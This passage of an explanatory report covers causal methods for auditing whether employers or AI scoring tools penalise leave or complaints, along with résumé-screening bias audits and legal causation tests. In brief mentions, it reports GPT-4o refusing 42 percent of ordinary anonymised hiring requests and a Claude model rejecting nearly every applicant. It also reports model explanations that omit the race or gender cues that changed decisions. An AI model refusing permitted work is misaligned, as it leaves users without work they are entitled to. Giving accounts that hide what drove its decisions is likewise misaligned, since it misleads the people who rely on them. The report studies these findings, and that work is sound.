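By the same reasoning, the share of low ratings if nobody complained is between 18 and 28 percent. Complaining could therefore have reduced the share by up to 25 percentage points or raised it by up to 75. Without further assumptions, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, however many workers the auditor studies.

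Assumptions can narrow the range of possible penalties that fit the records. If we assume that complaining never improves anyone's rating, the lower end of the range rises to zero. But that assumption can be wrong, since a cautious employer may treat someone more gently after they complain.

If people either complain or don't, and either get a low rating or don't, there are four types of people: those who get a low rating either way, those who never get one, those who get one only if they complain, and those who get one only if they don't. Nobody knows the share of each type, but the records restrict which combinations of shares are possible. A linear program, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a quantity under constraints, finds the smallest and largest effects among those combinations. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to compute ranges for larger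 causal graphs, including ranges for effects along chosen routes.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known true effects. When a hidden cause could affect all the variables, every interval was 100 points wide. In one group, the true effect was 15 points and the interval ran from −45 to 55. In a second dataset without hidden causes, the intervals for four groups defined by the same variables were 6 to 42 points wide. The interval for a route-specific effect averaged over everyone ran only from 17.7 to 18.4 points. Most of this precision came from assuming that there were no hidden causes and that the causal graph was correct.

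They also give a rule for using an interval. The model passes if the whole interval lies within a chosen tolerance of zero, such as 10 points, and fails if the whole interval lies outside that tolerance. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

### A range for the COMPAS scores

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) allows for hidden causes without requiring a complete graph in advance. A program first searches for causal graphs that fit the data, and the researchers discard those that contradict what they know, such as a graph in which a criminal charge changes someone's age. A second program then draws thousands of causal models that fit the graph and the data, and calculates the effect in each. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

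They applied this to the Florida records on COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, and asked how race, age and sex affected the chance of scoring above 5 out of 10. Some of the intervals, in percentage points, were:

| Characteristic | Kind of effect | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | through common causes | 23.5 to 27.7 | 4 |
| Age | direct | −23.5 to 0.1 | 24 |
| Sex | indirect | −5.8 to 17.4 | 23 |
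| Sex | through common causes | −12.8 to 15.2 | 28 |

For age, the interval for common causes was even wider. The paper's text gives its width as 42 points, but the endpoints listed elsewhere are 58 points apart. Only the result for race is precise enough to show the direction of the effect.

That precision depends on the graph. The researchers' chosen graph has no route from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are zero by construction, and the whole difference must come from common causes. Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for the same records includes such a route, through criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. An auditor who accepted the first graph could report that race had no effect on the scores.

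The 95 percent intervals also leave out results from causal models that fit the data, and which models are left out depends partly on how the program draws them. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest results to approximate the worst case. An employer that wants to certify that there is no penalty needs this wider range, because the true effect could lie outside the 95 percent interval.

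Employment records have one advantage here, because their dates rule out many arrows.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Bounds that allow for hidden causes of any strength are often too pessimistic. Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a result.

Suppose the estimate is that complaining lowered ratings by 0.3 points. The employer might object that many of those who complained were in disputes with their managers, and that the disputes lowered their ratings. A dispute that had the same effect before and after the complaint cancels out of the comparison, so only one that started or worsened between the two ratings could explain the estimate. If this happened to 60 percent of those who complained and 10 percent of the others, it would have to lower a rating by 0.6 points to explain the whole estimate, because 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.10)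 = 0.3. The auditor can compare this with the effects of causes she can measure. If getting a new manager lowers ratings by 0.1 points on average, the effect of the dispute would have to be six times as large.

A simple test for yes-or-no outcomes comes from the debate about smoking. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether a hidden trait made people both smoke and get lung cancer. If smokers got lung cancer nine times as often as nonsmokers, the trait could explain this only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

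In the table of dismissals above, people who complained were 1.9 times as likely to lose their jobs. Even if the auditor did not know that the two groups were alike beforehand, she could calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain this difference entirely. It would have to be at least 1.9 times as common among those who complained and raise the risk of dismissal at least 1.9 times. Meeting only these minimums is not enough, and if the two ratios are equal, each must be at least 1.9 + √(1.9 × 0.9), or about 3.2.

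An auditor who compares ratings before and after the complaints can also check her estimate against past trends. If the gap between the two groups' average ratings never moved by more than 0.1 from one quarter to the next before the complaints, she might allow for twice that movement afterwards. Her estimate of −0.3 then becomes a range from −0.5 to −0.1, which still shows a penalty. If she allows for more than three times the earlier movement, the range includes zero.

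An employer seeking a certificate has to work out how strong a hidden cause would need to be to conceal a penalty. Suppose the comparison finds that complaining had no effect on workers' ratings. There could still be a penalty of 0.2 if the ratings would otherwise have recovered by 0.2. If workers who had similarly bad quarters but did not complain usually recovered by 0.3, finding no effect is weak evidence that there was no penalty.

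### FairPFN and the claim to need no causal graph

*FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network of the same name that does not require the user to choose a causal graph. The network is trained in advance on artificial data and does not need retraining for each new table. A user gives it a table of past cases and marks one column as protected, and it predicts new cases with the effect of that column supposedly removed.

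They trained it on data from about 1.5 million artificial causal systems, as follows:

1. A program creates a random causal system with a yes-or-no protected attribute.
2. It generates records in which the attribute can affect both the inputs and the outcome.
3. It deletes every arrow leading out of the attribute and generates the outcomes again.
4. The network receives the original records and learns to predict the new outcomes.

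Robertson and colleagues tested the network on 600 artificial datasets of six kinds, for which they knew the true effects. In 40 percent of the datasets, no rival method did better on both accuracy and removing the effect, even though some rivals had information about the true causes. The average effect remaining in the predictions was usually small, but it reached about 20 percentage points in some datasets, mostly those with fewer than 250 records.

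They also used two real datasets, on American law students and on incomes in the 1994 census. In both, the average remaining effect of race was below one percentage point. The largest change in any one person's prediction was below 5 points in the law school data. For the census data, the maximum is 20 points in the paper's text but 75 in the caption of one chart.

Nobody knows the true effect of race in these real datasets. To measure how much of that effect remained in FairPFN's predictions, the researchers assumed a causal graph for each dataset and used it to estimate how each person's records would have looked if their race were different. FairPFN can make predictions without a graph, but the researchers needed one to check the results.

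FairPFN's training on artificial systems also assumes that nothing causes the protected attribute. Leave and complaints violate this assumption because they nearly always have causes, such as illness or bad treatment. When Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on data in which the protected attribute did have causes, it behaved like an ordinary classifier and stopped removing the attribute's effect.

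More training cannot fully solve this problem. Imagine two companies where everyone who takes leave is ill and nobody else is. At the first, managers lower ratings by 0.4 because of the leave. At the second, the illness lowers ratings by 0.4 and the leave has no effect. If the records contain only leave and ratings, the two companies' data can be identical. Any program given this data will make the same correction for both, so it will be wrong about at least one.

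Tests by other researchers do not fill the gap. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) tested FairPFN on 120 prediction tasks from American census surveys. FairPFN's results differed less between groups than those of models without a fairness constraint, but it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one only 69.5 percent of the time, the lowest figure among the models compared. The paper measured differences between groups, which are not causal effects, and notes that FairPFN was designed for a different goal.

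In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) show that several similar networks for estimating causal effects can stay biased however much data they receive. Their training leads the networks to underestimate confounding even when the confounders are in the data. The paper's proposed correction assumes that the data include every confounder. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) adds that existing networks of this kind use a single outcome for each person instead of a history. An auditor who relied on one would lose the dates needed for before-and-after comparisons.

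A pretrained network can instead output a range of possible answers. Bellot and Dhir trained one on artificial systems that cover every possible causal relationship between variables with a limited number of values. In tests on pairs of yes-or-no variables, its ranges almost always contained the true answer. With 400 records, the ranges averaged 63 points wide, the same as those from a much slower method.

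## What audits have found about leakage through proxies

Researchers have tried several of these methods on working models. Most of their audits test language models that score résumés, and most vary race or gender rather than a protected activity. They still show how much a model can infer once the obvious fields are gone, and whether that information changes its scores.

### PopResume and effects that cancel out

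An audit that changes only the name on a résumé cannot measure effects that operate through education or experience. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, therefore built 60,884 résumés whose details vary together much as they do among American workers. They took gender, race, age, state and education from a 2023 census survey and estimated years of experience from a long-running survey of households. They drew first names to match gender and age, and surnames to match race. They used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé for a nurse, schoolteacher, software developer, accountant or construction laborer.

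Four language models read the résumés as text. Four models that handle images read them as pictures, with and without a photo of the applicant. Each model scored the applicant's fit with a job description from 0 to 100. Five occupations, three formats, two characteristics (gender and race) and four models for each format made 120 cases.

Yu and colleagues split the effect of gender or race on the score into three parts. One part operates through education and experience, which they class as legitimate, and another through name and state, which they class as proxies. They call the rest the direct effect. In six of the 120 cases, the direct effect and the combined indirect effect had opposite signs and the total was too close to zero to detect, so an auditor who compared only outcomes would have found no effect.

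The table shows two of these cases. The numbers are points on the 100-point scale, and positive numbers favor men.

| Route | GPT-4o-mini, software developers | Mistral 7B, construction laborers |
|---|---|---|
| Education and experience | +1.63 | +0.24 |
| Name and state | −0.78 | +2.43 |
| Direct | −0.88 | −2.43 |
| Total | −0.03 | +0.24 |

Among software developers, men gained 1.63 points through education and experience and lost 1.66 by the other routes. By these estimates, a man would score lower than a woman with the same qualifications, even though being male made almost no difference on average.

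The result for construction laborers is less convincing because the two large effects are almost exact opposites. First names usually indicate gender in these data, and with few men who have women's names, it is hard to tell whether the model was responding to the name or to something else. An estimate can then easily overstate the effect through one route and make an offsetting error in the other. Education and experience accounted for most of the opposing effect in only two of the six cases, and those two are the best evidence that real effects canceled out.

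If an applicant's gender changes but the name and everything else stay the same, a résumé without a photo is identical word for word, so the true direct effect must be zero. Yet Yu and colleagues report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases without photos, which they explain by saying that models infer gender or race from details such as names and education. The estimation method is a more likely explanation, because it sorts names into a few types, states into four regions and seven levels of education into three, and differences within those groups can show up as direct effects. The 49 cases suggest that something in the résumés linked gender or race to the score, but it could have been the name, the address or the qualifications.

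Adding a photo, which can show gender directly, noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest change was in InternVL2-8B's scores for construction laborers, where men's advantage rose from 0.07 to 7.16 points.

Yu and colleagues have not yet tested their method on a model with a deliberately added bias, which would show how well it separates the routes. An audit of leave would also have to classify the routes differently, because time away can reduce a person's years of experience and so could lower their score through a route that *PopResume* treats as legitimate.

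### Removing the name

Deleting the name is sometimes enough to remove most gender bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format with 12 pairs of male and female names. The models favored women, and removing the name eliminated nearly all of that advantage. An instruction to be neutral about gender made no meaningful difference. However, anonymizing also led to refusals, with GPT-4o rejecting 42 percent of requests when the privacy filter clashed with its own safety filter.

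Removing the names unsurprisingly worked, because they were the gender cue that the test varied, but real résumés contain other cues. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a line to anonymized résumés saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored applicants from the historically Black colleges despite instructions not to discriminate. Across this test and a similar one with names, the gap in interview rates reached 7.6 percentage points.

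The way people express themselves can affect a model's ratings even when their names do not. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that Rao and colleagues found in 2025 that swapping names associated with a gender, caste or region in Indian interview transcripts had no significant effect. According to Tan, Khoo and colleagues in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Rao and colleagues also found that models rated Indian transcripts below British ones, and linked the gap to features of the language. Some of those features may be relevant to a job, but a test that swapped only names would have missed the gap.

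The direction of the bias has changed over time. In a 2004 field experiment, American employers called back applicants with White-sounding names 50 percent more often than those with Black-sounding names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models, using 24,024 pairs of applications for each. Only one model favored White-sounding names, and the paper reports that the bias reversed direction between older and newer models. Karvonen and Marks also found that any bias favored Black and female applicants.

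### Instructions and realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks also showed that a bias can be absent from a simple test and appear under more realistic conditions. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the gap between Black and White applicants was near or below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 points, even though the prompts still included the instruction not to discriminate.

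The effect of each change was hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no for a job at Meta. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the job was also highly selective. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in the selective test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

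Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Because a model's explanations may not reveal bias, an employer that adds "ignore any medical leave" to its prompt should test the exact prompt it uses.

### Why two audits of anonymized résumés disagree

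Tan and colleagues generated 100 résumés for jobs advertised in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, covering four ethnicities and two genders. The versions had no names and differed only in a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which mentioned things like volunteering at a mosque or building computers. The models tested scored 0.93 to 1.00 at identifying the intended ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 at identifying the intended gender, where 1 is perfect.

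Weak clues to gender can add up. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 at inferring gender when it saw only the languages, about the same as with no clues. Its score rose to 0.77 when the researchers added activities, to 0.86 when they also added volunteering, and to 0.98 when they also added hobbies.

The 18 models in the main test also treated the groups differently. The models compared each version with the same résumé without the extra section, and could declare a tie. On average, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men usually had the highest win rate and Indian applicants the lowest.

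Tan and colleagues concluded that languages were the main clue to ethnicity, but they removed languages last and so never tested the other clues without them. Chen and Xiao (2026) ran such a test in *Beyond the Name*, using 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney. Every résumé listed English as the only language, while the other details suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine models identified the background correctly 76 percent of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, accuracy ranged from 9 to 69 percent across models.

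Yet this information barely affected the scores. Chen and Xiao put any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants below 0.13 points out of 100. When the models had to choose between two résumés, they mostly picked whichever came first. In these forced choices, minority applicants were selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, far below the 0.8 ratio that American agencies use as a warning sign. This apparent bias vanished when the models could declare a tie, which seven of the nine did at least 94 percent of the time.

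The same problem may affect lending audits. According to *Can AI Judge You?*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found that ties and order preferences were about as large as the demographic effects in an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage.

The résumés are a likely reason Tan and colleagues found larger differences. Their résumés had small weaknesses, which left room for scores to rise or fall, while Chen and Xiao's applicants met every mandatory requirement and most models shortlisted all of them. Forced choices cannot explain the larger differences, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and tested each pair in both orders. They also varied the applicants' stated languages, which can affect decisions by themselves. When only the stated language differed, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models they tested. Their models included larger commercial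 ones, while Chen and Xiao used open-weight models of modest size.

The two teams also emphasized different measures. Even with an average gap of 0.13 points, a few résumés could have lost more. Tan and colleagues checked for this by counting how often each group reached the highest score for a job. Chen and Xiao tried the same measure, but their results were too imprecise to show a consistent ranking.

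Tan and colleagues added a section to each résumé that was irrelevant to the job, so every version should have tied for the highest score. On average, a group reached the highest score for only about 30 percent of jobs, while the best and worst groups differed by about 6 percentage points. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from sensitivity to irrelevant wording in general. Before testing a line about a past complaint, an auditor should measure how much the score changes when she edits an unrelated line, such as a hobby.

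### Finding and erasing information inside a model

Researchers with access to a model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes between reading an input and producing an answer. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a trait such as an applicant's gender from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

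Concept erasure changes activations to remove a particular piece of information. Karvonen and Marks used a form of it called affine concept editing. They compared a model's average activations for text about two groups, such as Black and White people, and treated the difference as a direction that represents race. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

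edited activations = original activations − (position − midpoint) × direction

If the groups' averages are at positions 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4. Every applicant moves to 4, wherever they started, and the rest of their activations stay the same.

In four open-weight models, this edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also reduced the bias caused by college names, even though the researchers had found the direction using other text that signaled race more explicitly. This is fairly good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and used it.

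Erasure does not always work under new conditions. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) searched two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, for the part of their activations that represented race. Averaging that part across applicants reduced Gemma's bias by 37 to 57 percent. An edit developed for university admissions also worked for hiring, but it could fail when the researchers changed the format of the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer of much larger models, which may be why their results held up better.

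Another method, LEACE, changes the activations as little as possible while giving both groups the same average. This mathematically guarantees that, on the data used to fit LEACE, no weighted sum of the activations can predict the group better than a constant guess. This property is called linear guardedness.

The guarantee leaves a large gap. Suppose 100 employees took leave and 100 did not, and the activations after erasure consist of a single number:

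| Performance rating | Took leave | Did not take leave |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 people at 0.6 | 20 people at 0 |
| High | 20 people at 1.6 | 80 people at 1.0 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The averages match, so the erasure passes. But among employees with low ratings, everyone at 0.6 took leave and no one at 0 did. Anyone who also knows the rating can identify every leave-taker. A model flexible enough to treat the four values separately can identify them even without the rating.

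He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this is a general problem. If the sensitive fact is associated with the outcome a model is meant to predict, no edit can equalize the averages both overall and within each outcome group without destroying the linear information about the outcome. They demonstrated this with chest X-rays, using LEACE to hide whether patients had a chest tube while keeping the data useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung. An attack that used only the edited data did worse at detecting the tube than guessing from the diagnosis, which made the data look safe, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

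The researchers' alternative equalizes the averages within each outcome group. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost, but they claim only that its leakage stayed within a set margin of LEACE's. An employer that erases leave from a performance model could face the same difficulty, because leave is also associated with logged output.

Retraining can also bring back erased information. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) tested this on image generators that researchers had edited not to produce pictures of guns. Several erasure methods worked at first but weakened after further training. The paper's own method remained effective through 600 training steps. Hiring models may behave differently, but an audit from before an update is weak evidence about the updated model.

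### Audits of protected activity itself

Few audits vary protected activity. Published work on language models in hiring focuses on race and gender, with little on leave, union membership or past complaints.

In one of the closest tests, Veldanda and colleagues asked Claude, Bard and GPT in 2023 whether résumés suited a type of job, varying details such as the applicant's pregnancy or political views. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) reports that they found limited bias on both. However, pregnancy is a status rather than the exercise of a right, and much newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Kamruzzaman and Kim that documented bias against candidates with disabilities. This is relevant to accommodation requests, which usually reveal a disability.

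*BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether people with gaps in their employment perform as well as people without them. All ten leaned toward yes, with GPT-5.2 agreeing most strongly and DeepSeek V3.2 least. But DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B leaned slightly toward no when the statement was worded positively. The test measured stated opinions rather than how the models score résumés, and it did not specify that the gaps were due to leave.

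The most specific evidence about performance scores so far is an allegation in the Meta suit. According to Holland & Hart, one plaintiff says her AI-adoption score fell because the system counted her leave as a gap.

Audits of racial and gender bias give good reason to doubt that deleting a field or adding an instruction will stop a model from penalizing people for taking leave. They cannot show whether a model penalizes leave, or by how much. Developers have worked to reduce racial and gender bias, and Karvonen and Marks think biases that have received less attention are likely to persist. A model that favors Black or female applicants could still rate whistleblowers lower.

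Language models can learn from public text which languages and hobbies are common in a group, but a complaint may leave traces, such as a sudden transfer, only in a company's own records. A general-purpose model might not recognize that pattern, while one trained on the company's past decisions could. Most résumé audits keep qualifications fixed, so they cannot measure the effect of output lost during leave.

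An audit of leave could compare four versions of the same résumé. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| Résumé | Score |
|---|---|
| No gap | 80 |
| One-year gap for travel | 77 |
| One-year gap for parental leave | 75 |
| One-year gap with no explanation | 72 |

Parental leave lowers the applicant's score by 5 points. A gap of the same length for travel lowers it by 3, so the other 2 points come from the reason for the gap. If the employer tried to protect her by deleting the words "parental leave", the gap would be unexplained and her score would fall by another 3 points.

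## Matching legal tests to causal quantities

An auditor might report that complaining raised the risk of dismissal by 16 percentage points, or that taking leave lowered scores by 0.4 points on average. These figures describe groups, but most retaliation suits concern one person who lost a job. Each legal test resembles a causal quantity an auditor can estimate, but the differences between them can change the outcome of a case.

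In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court wrote that courts applying the but-for test should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage as a sign that American law treats discrimination as causal. The test concerns one person's outcome, so an average effect cannot settle a but-for claim. The average can be zero even if some people lost their jobs because they took leave, and even a large average does not identify those people.

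### The probability of necessity

When nobody can recompute a person's decision, the closest statistical counterpart to the but-for test is the probability of necessity, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 1999. For leave and layoffs, it is:

PN = P(would have kept the job without leave | took leave and lost the job)

Records usually cannot show exactly what share of leave-takers who lost their jobs would have kept them if they had not taken leave. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) derived the tightest possible limits on that share.

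Suppose an employer lays off 30 percent of leave-takers and 10 percent of comparable workers. Out of 100 leave-takers, 30 lose their jobs, and 10 would have lost them without taking leave. Even if all ten are among the 30, the other 20 lost their jobs because of leave, so PN is at least 20 out of 30, or 67 percent. It could be as high as 100 percent, if leave somehow saved the jobs of those ten. The lower limit depends only on the relative risk (RR), the ratio of the two layoff rates:

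PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR

If the employer instead lays off 18 percent of leave-takers and 10 percent of the others, the probability that leave caused a given leave-taker's layoff is at least 8 out of 18, or 44 percent. At least eight of every 100 leave-takers still lose their jobs because of leave. But none of the 18 who are laid off can show from these rates alone that leave was probably the reason.

Courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a PN above 50 percent. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites litigation over silicone breast implants, in which a federal court in California required proof that the implants had doubled the risk of disease. Tian and Pearl call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not" because it relies on the lower limit of PN. A relative risk of 1.8 would fail the test, even though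 the PN could be anywhere from 44 to 100 percent.

A doubling rule would work badly in retaliation cases. An employer that kept the ratio just below 2 could never lose on the statistics alone, no matter how many people it dismissed for taking leave. If the ratio were 3, all 30 dismissed leave-takers could win, including as many as ten who would have lost their jobs anyway.

The lower limit assumes no confounding, meaning that leave-takers would have lost their jobs at the same rate as the comparison group if they had not taken leave. If illness would have raised their rate from 10 to 15 percent even without leave, the limit falls from 67 to 50 percent. The formula also treats both rates as exact. With 100 people in each group, a 95 percent interval for a relative risk of 3 runs from about 1.6 to 5.8, and the bottom of that interval gives a limit of 36 percent.

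PN equals its lower limit if leave never saves anyone's job, an assumption that statisticians call monotonicity. An employee may want to dispute this assumption, since proof that the employer spared some leave-takers because of their leave would strengthen the case of those it dismissed. Suppose that in the 18 percent case, two of the ten people who would have lost their jobs without leave kept them because they were on leave. Only eight of the 18 who were dismissed would then have lost their jobs anyway, so PN rises to 10 out of 18, or 56 percent.

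Knowing part of the causal graph can also narrow the limits, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains. For example, people may have joined their departments long before anyone took leave, so the leave cannot have affected which department they were in. The auditor can then calculate the limits for each department:

| Department | Leave-takers who lost their jobs | Comparable workers who lost their jobs | Lower limit of PN |
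|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 15 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 87% |
| Accounts | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 0% |
| Both | 18 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 44% |

A dismissed salesperson now has strong statistical evidence, although the company-wide figures were not enough.

Experiments alone can give the wrong answer about individuals. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, 16 of 1,000 patients die when researchers assign them a drug, and 14 of 1,000 die without it. These rates suggest that the drug caused only one-eighth of the deaths among people who took it. But in records of patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. According to the experiment, about 28 of these 2,000 people would have died without the drug. The 28 who avoided it and died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have survived without the drug, and their PN is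 100 percent.

An employer can't assign leave at random, but an auditor who knows the scoring formula and what the inputs would have been without the leave can determine PN for each worker, which is more informative than any group statistic. In the layoff example, PN is 100 percent for the worker with a daily output of 1.0 and zero for the worker with 0.5. A PN of 67 percent for a whole workforce may be an average over workers like these two.

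### Where the matches hold and break

The other legal tests correspond to different causal quantities:

| Legal test | Closest causal quantity | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | total effect on one person's decision | a statute may permit some of the routes |
| Motivating factor | effect on the decision-maker's reasons | leave can lower a score without being anyone's reason |
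| Contributing factor | harmful effect along at least one route | courts disagree about whether mere influence is enough |
| Same-decision defense | the person's decision without the activity | the activity's consequences may or may not stay fixed |
| Negative factor | no harmful effect along any forbidden route | some courts still require but-for cause |

In *Price Waterhouse*, the justices explained a motivating factor as one the employer would truthfully give if asked for its reasons at the moment of decision. Anand and colleagues use this description to distinguish motivating factors from contributing ones. In the layoff example, a truthful manager would have to give the leave as a reason for the low rating, but the leave was nobody's reason for the low output, which the work log only recorded. A path-specific effect can therefore separate the manager's motive from the missed days.

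In *Murray*, both the majority and the dissent at the Second Circuit thought that a whistleblower's report must make dismissal more likely to count as a contributing factor. Judge Pérez, dissenting, agreed that it would not be enough if whistleblowing only moved a firing from Friday to Monday. An auditor could try to measure this by asking whether the probability of dismissal would have been lower without the report. But the wording that most other appeals courts use, "tends to affect in any way", would include a change of day if taken literally.

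Many courts also let an employee prove a contributing factor by showing that the employer knew of her activity and acted against her soon afterward. The Eighth Circuit makes an exception when an event between the activity and the discipline independently justified the discipline. The Second Circuit regarded this method of proof as specific to the law for federal employees. Timing is weak evidence of an effect when a worker's ratings were already falling.

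The same-decision defense depends on what the employer would have done in the absence of the report, which can mean removing only the report or removing its consequences too. Anand and colleagues apply the defense to Sarah, the hypothetical employee who lost her job when her only customer left over a fraud she had reported. They concede that her employer would probably win, because it would have fired her even if the customer had left for another reason. That reasoning removes the report but keeps the customer's departure. If Sarah had said nothing, the customer might have stayed and she might have kept her job.

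The same choice decides the case of the worker with a daily output of 1.0, even though both sides agree on every number. If the employer may keep her missed output in the comparison, an honest rating would have given her a score of 5.5, and the defense succeeds. If the employer must assume she worked the full quarter, an honest rating would have given her 7.0, and the defense fails.

The FMLA's negative-factor rule comes closest to requiring zero penalty along every forbidden route. It applies to each person, so an average penalty of zero is not enough, and it applies even when the penalty doesn't change the decision. Which routes are forbidden still depends on the decision being made, as the bonus rule shows.

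### The hostile rating on its own

Suppose a court decides that the employer may count the output a worker missed during leave, so that only the effect of the manager's resentment is unlawful. The table shows what removing each effect would do. In the last row, the cutoff rises from 6 to 6.7.

| Daily output and cutoff | Actual score | Without the resentment | Without the missed days | Without either |
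|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, cutoff 6 | 5.85, loses job | 6.25, keeps job | 8.1, keeps job | 8.5, keeps job |
| 1.0, cutoff 6 | 5.1, loses job | 5.5, loses job | 6.6, keeps job | 7.0, keeps job |
| 1.0, cutoff 6.7 | 5.1, loses job | 5.5, loses job | 6.6, loses job | 7.0, keeps job |

At the original cutoff, the resentment was a but-for cause of the faster worker's dismissal, so she wins under all the tests. The worker with a daily output of 1.0 would have lost her job even with an honest rating, so she loses under the but-for test. She is now in the same position as the slowest worker was when the court counted the whole effect of leave. Under the contributing-factor test, she can show that the resentment lowered her score, but the employer can defend itself by proving that the honest score would have been 5.5.

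The federal appeals court for the western states decided a case with this structure, *Parker v. BNSF Railway Co.*, in May 2025. Curtis Rookaird, a conductor, said the railroad BNSF had fired him for testing the air brakes on railcars, an act federal law protected. After a trial without a jury, the judge found that the test had contributed to the firing but that BNSF had proved its same-decision defense. An 11-judge panel of the appeals court upheld the judgment for BNSF.

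### When either cause would have been enough

If the worker objects to the resentment, the employer can point out that the missed days alone would have lowered her score to 5.5, below the cutoff of 6.7. If she objects to the missed days, the employer can point out that the resentment alone would have lowered her score to 6.6, also below the cutoff. Both statements are true, yet she would have kept her job if she had not taken leave.

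If the law forbids the effects of both the resentment and the missed days, the court should remove them together, and the but-for test gives the right answer. The employee loses under that test only if the missed days are a lawful reason to fire her, because removing the resentment alone would not have saved her job.

The tort-law exception that Justice Kennedy acknowledged in *Nassar* covers this situation. The usual example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Neither fire is a but-for cause, so the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats each as a cause. By the same reasoning, the resentment caused the dismissal at a cutoff of 6.7, because it was enough by itself. At a cutoff of 6, the rule would not help her, because the resentment alone would have left her with 6.6. Kennedy did not say whether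 a retaliation plaintiff could use the rule.

Tian and Pearl acknowledge that the probability of necessity is too crude for processes with several stages, because the steps between the cause and the outcome matter. Formal theories of actual causation take those steps into account. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed one influential definition with Pearl and later revised it. In the revised version, a fact is a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome while some chosen set of other facts (the "witness") stayed as they actually were.

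Suppose a manager fires a whistleblower on Monday for her report. Head office was going to close her team on Tuesday and dismiss everyone still on it. She would have lost her job even without the report, so the report was not a but-for cause. But head office never dismissed her. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the report, she keeps her job, so the report was an actual cause of her dismissal.

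Whistleblower laws divide the question similarly. The employee must prove that her report contributed to the employer's action, which resembles actual causation. Under the same-decision defense, the employer must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report, which resembles the but-for test with the burden on the employer. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) compares Halpern's definition with the probability of necessity in an invented lending case. It concludes that the probability of necessity attributes the refusal of a woman's loan to the wrong cause because that measure has no counterpart to the witness in Halpern's definition.

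The theory does not fully settle the case with the cutoff of 6.7, because Halpern's revised and earlier definitions classify the rating differently. If output stays at 30 units, even an honest rating would give a score of only 5.5, which is below the cutoff. The revised definition therefore treats the low output and the low rating together as the cause, and each as part of it. The earlier definition also allows other facts to change. If output were 60 units, the score would be 6.6 with the low rating and 7.0 with an honest one, so the rating counts as a cause by itself.

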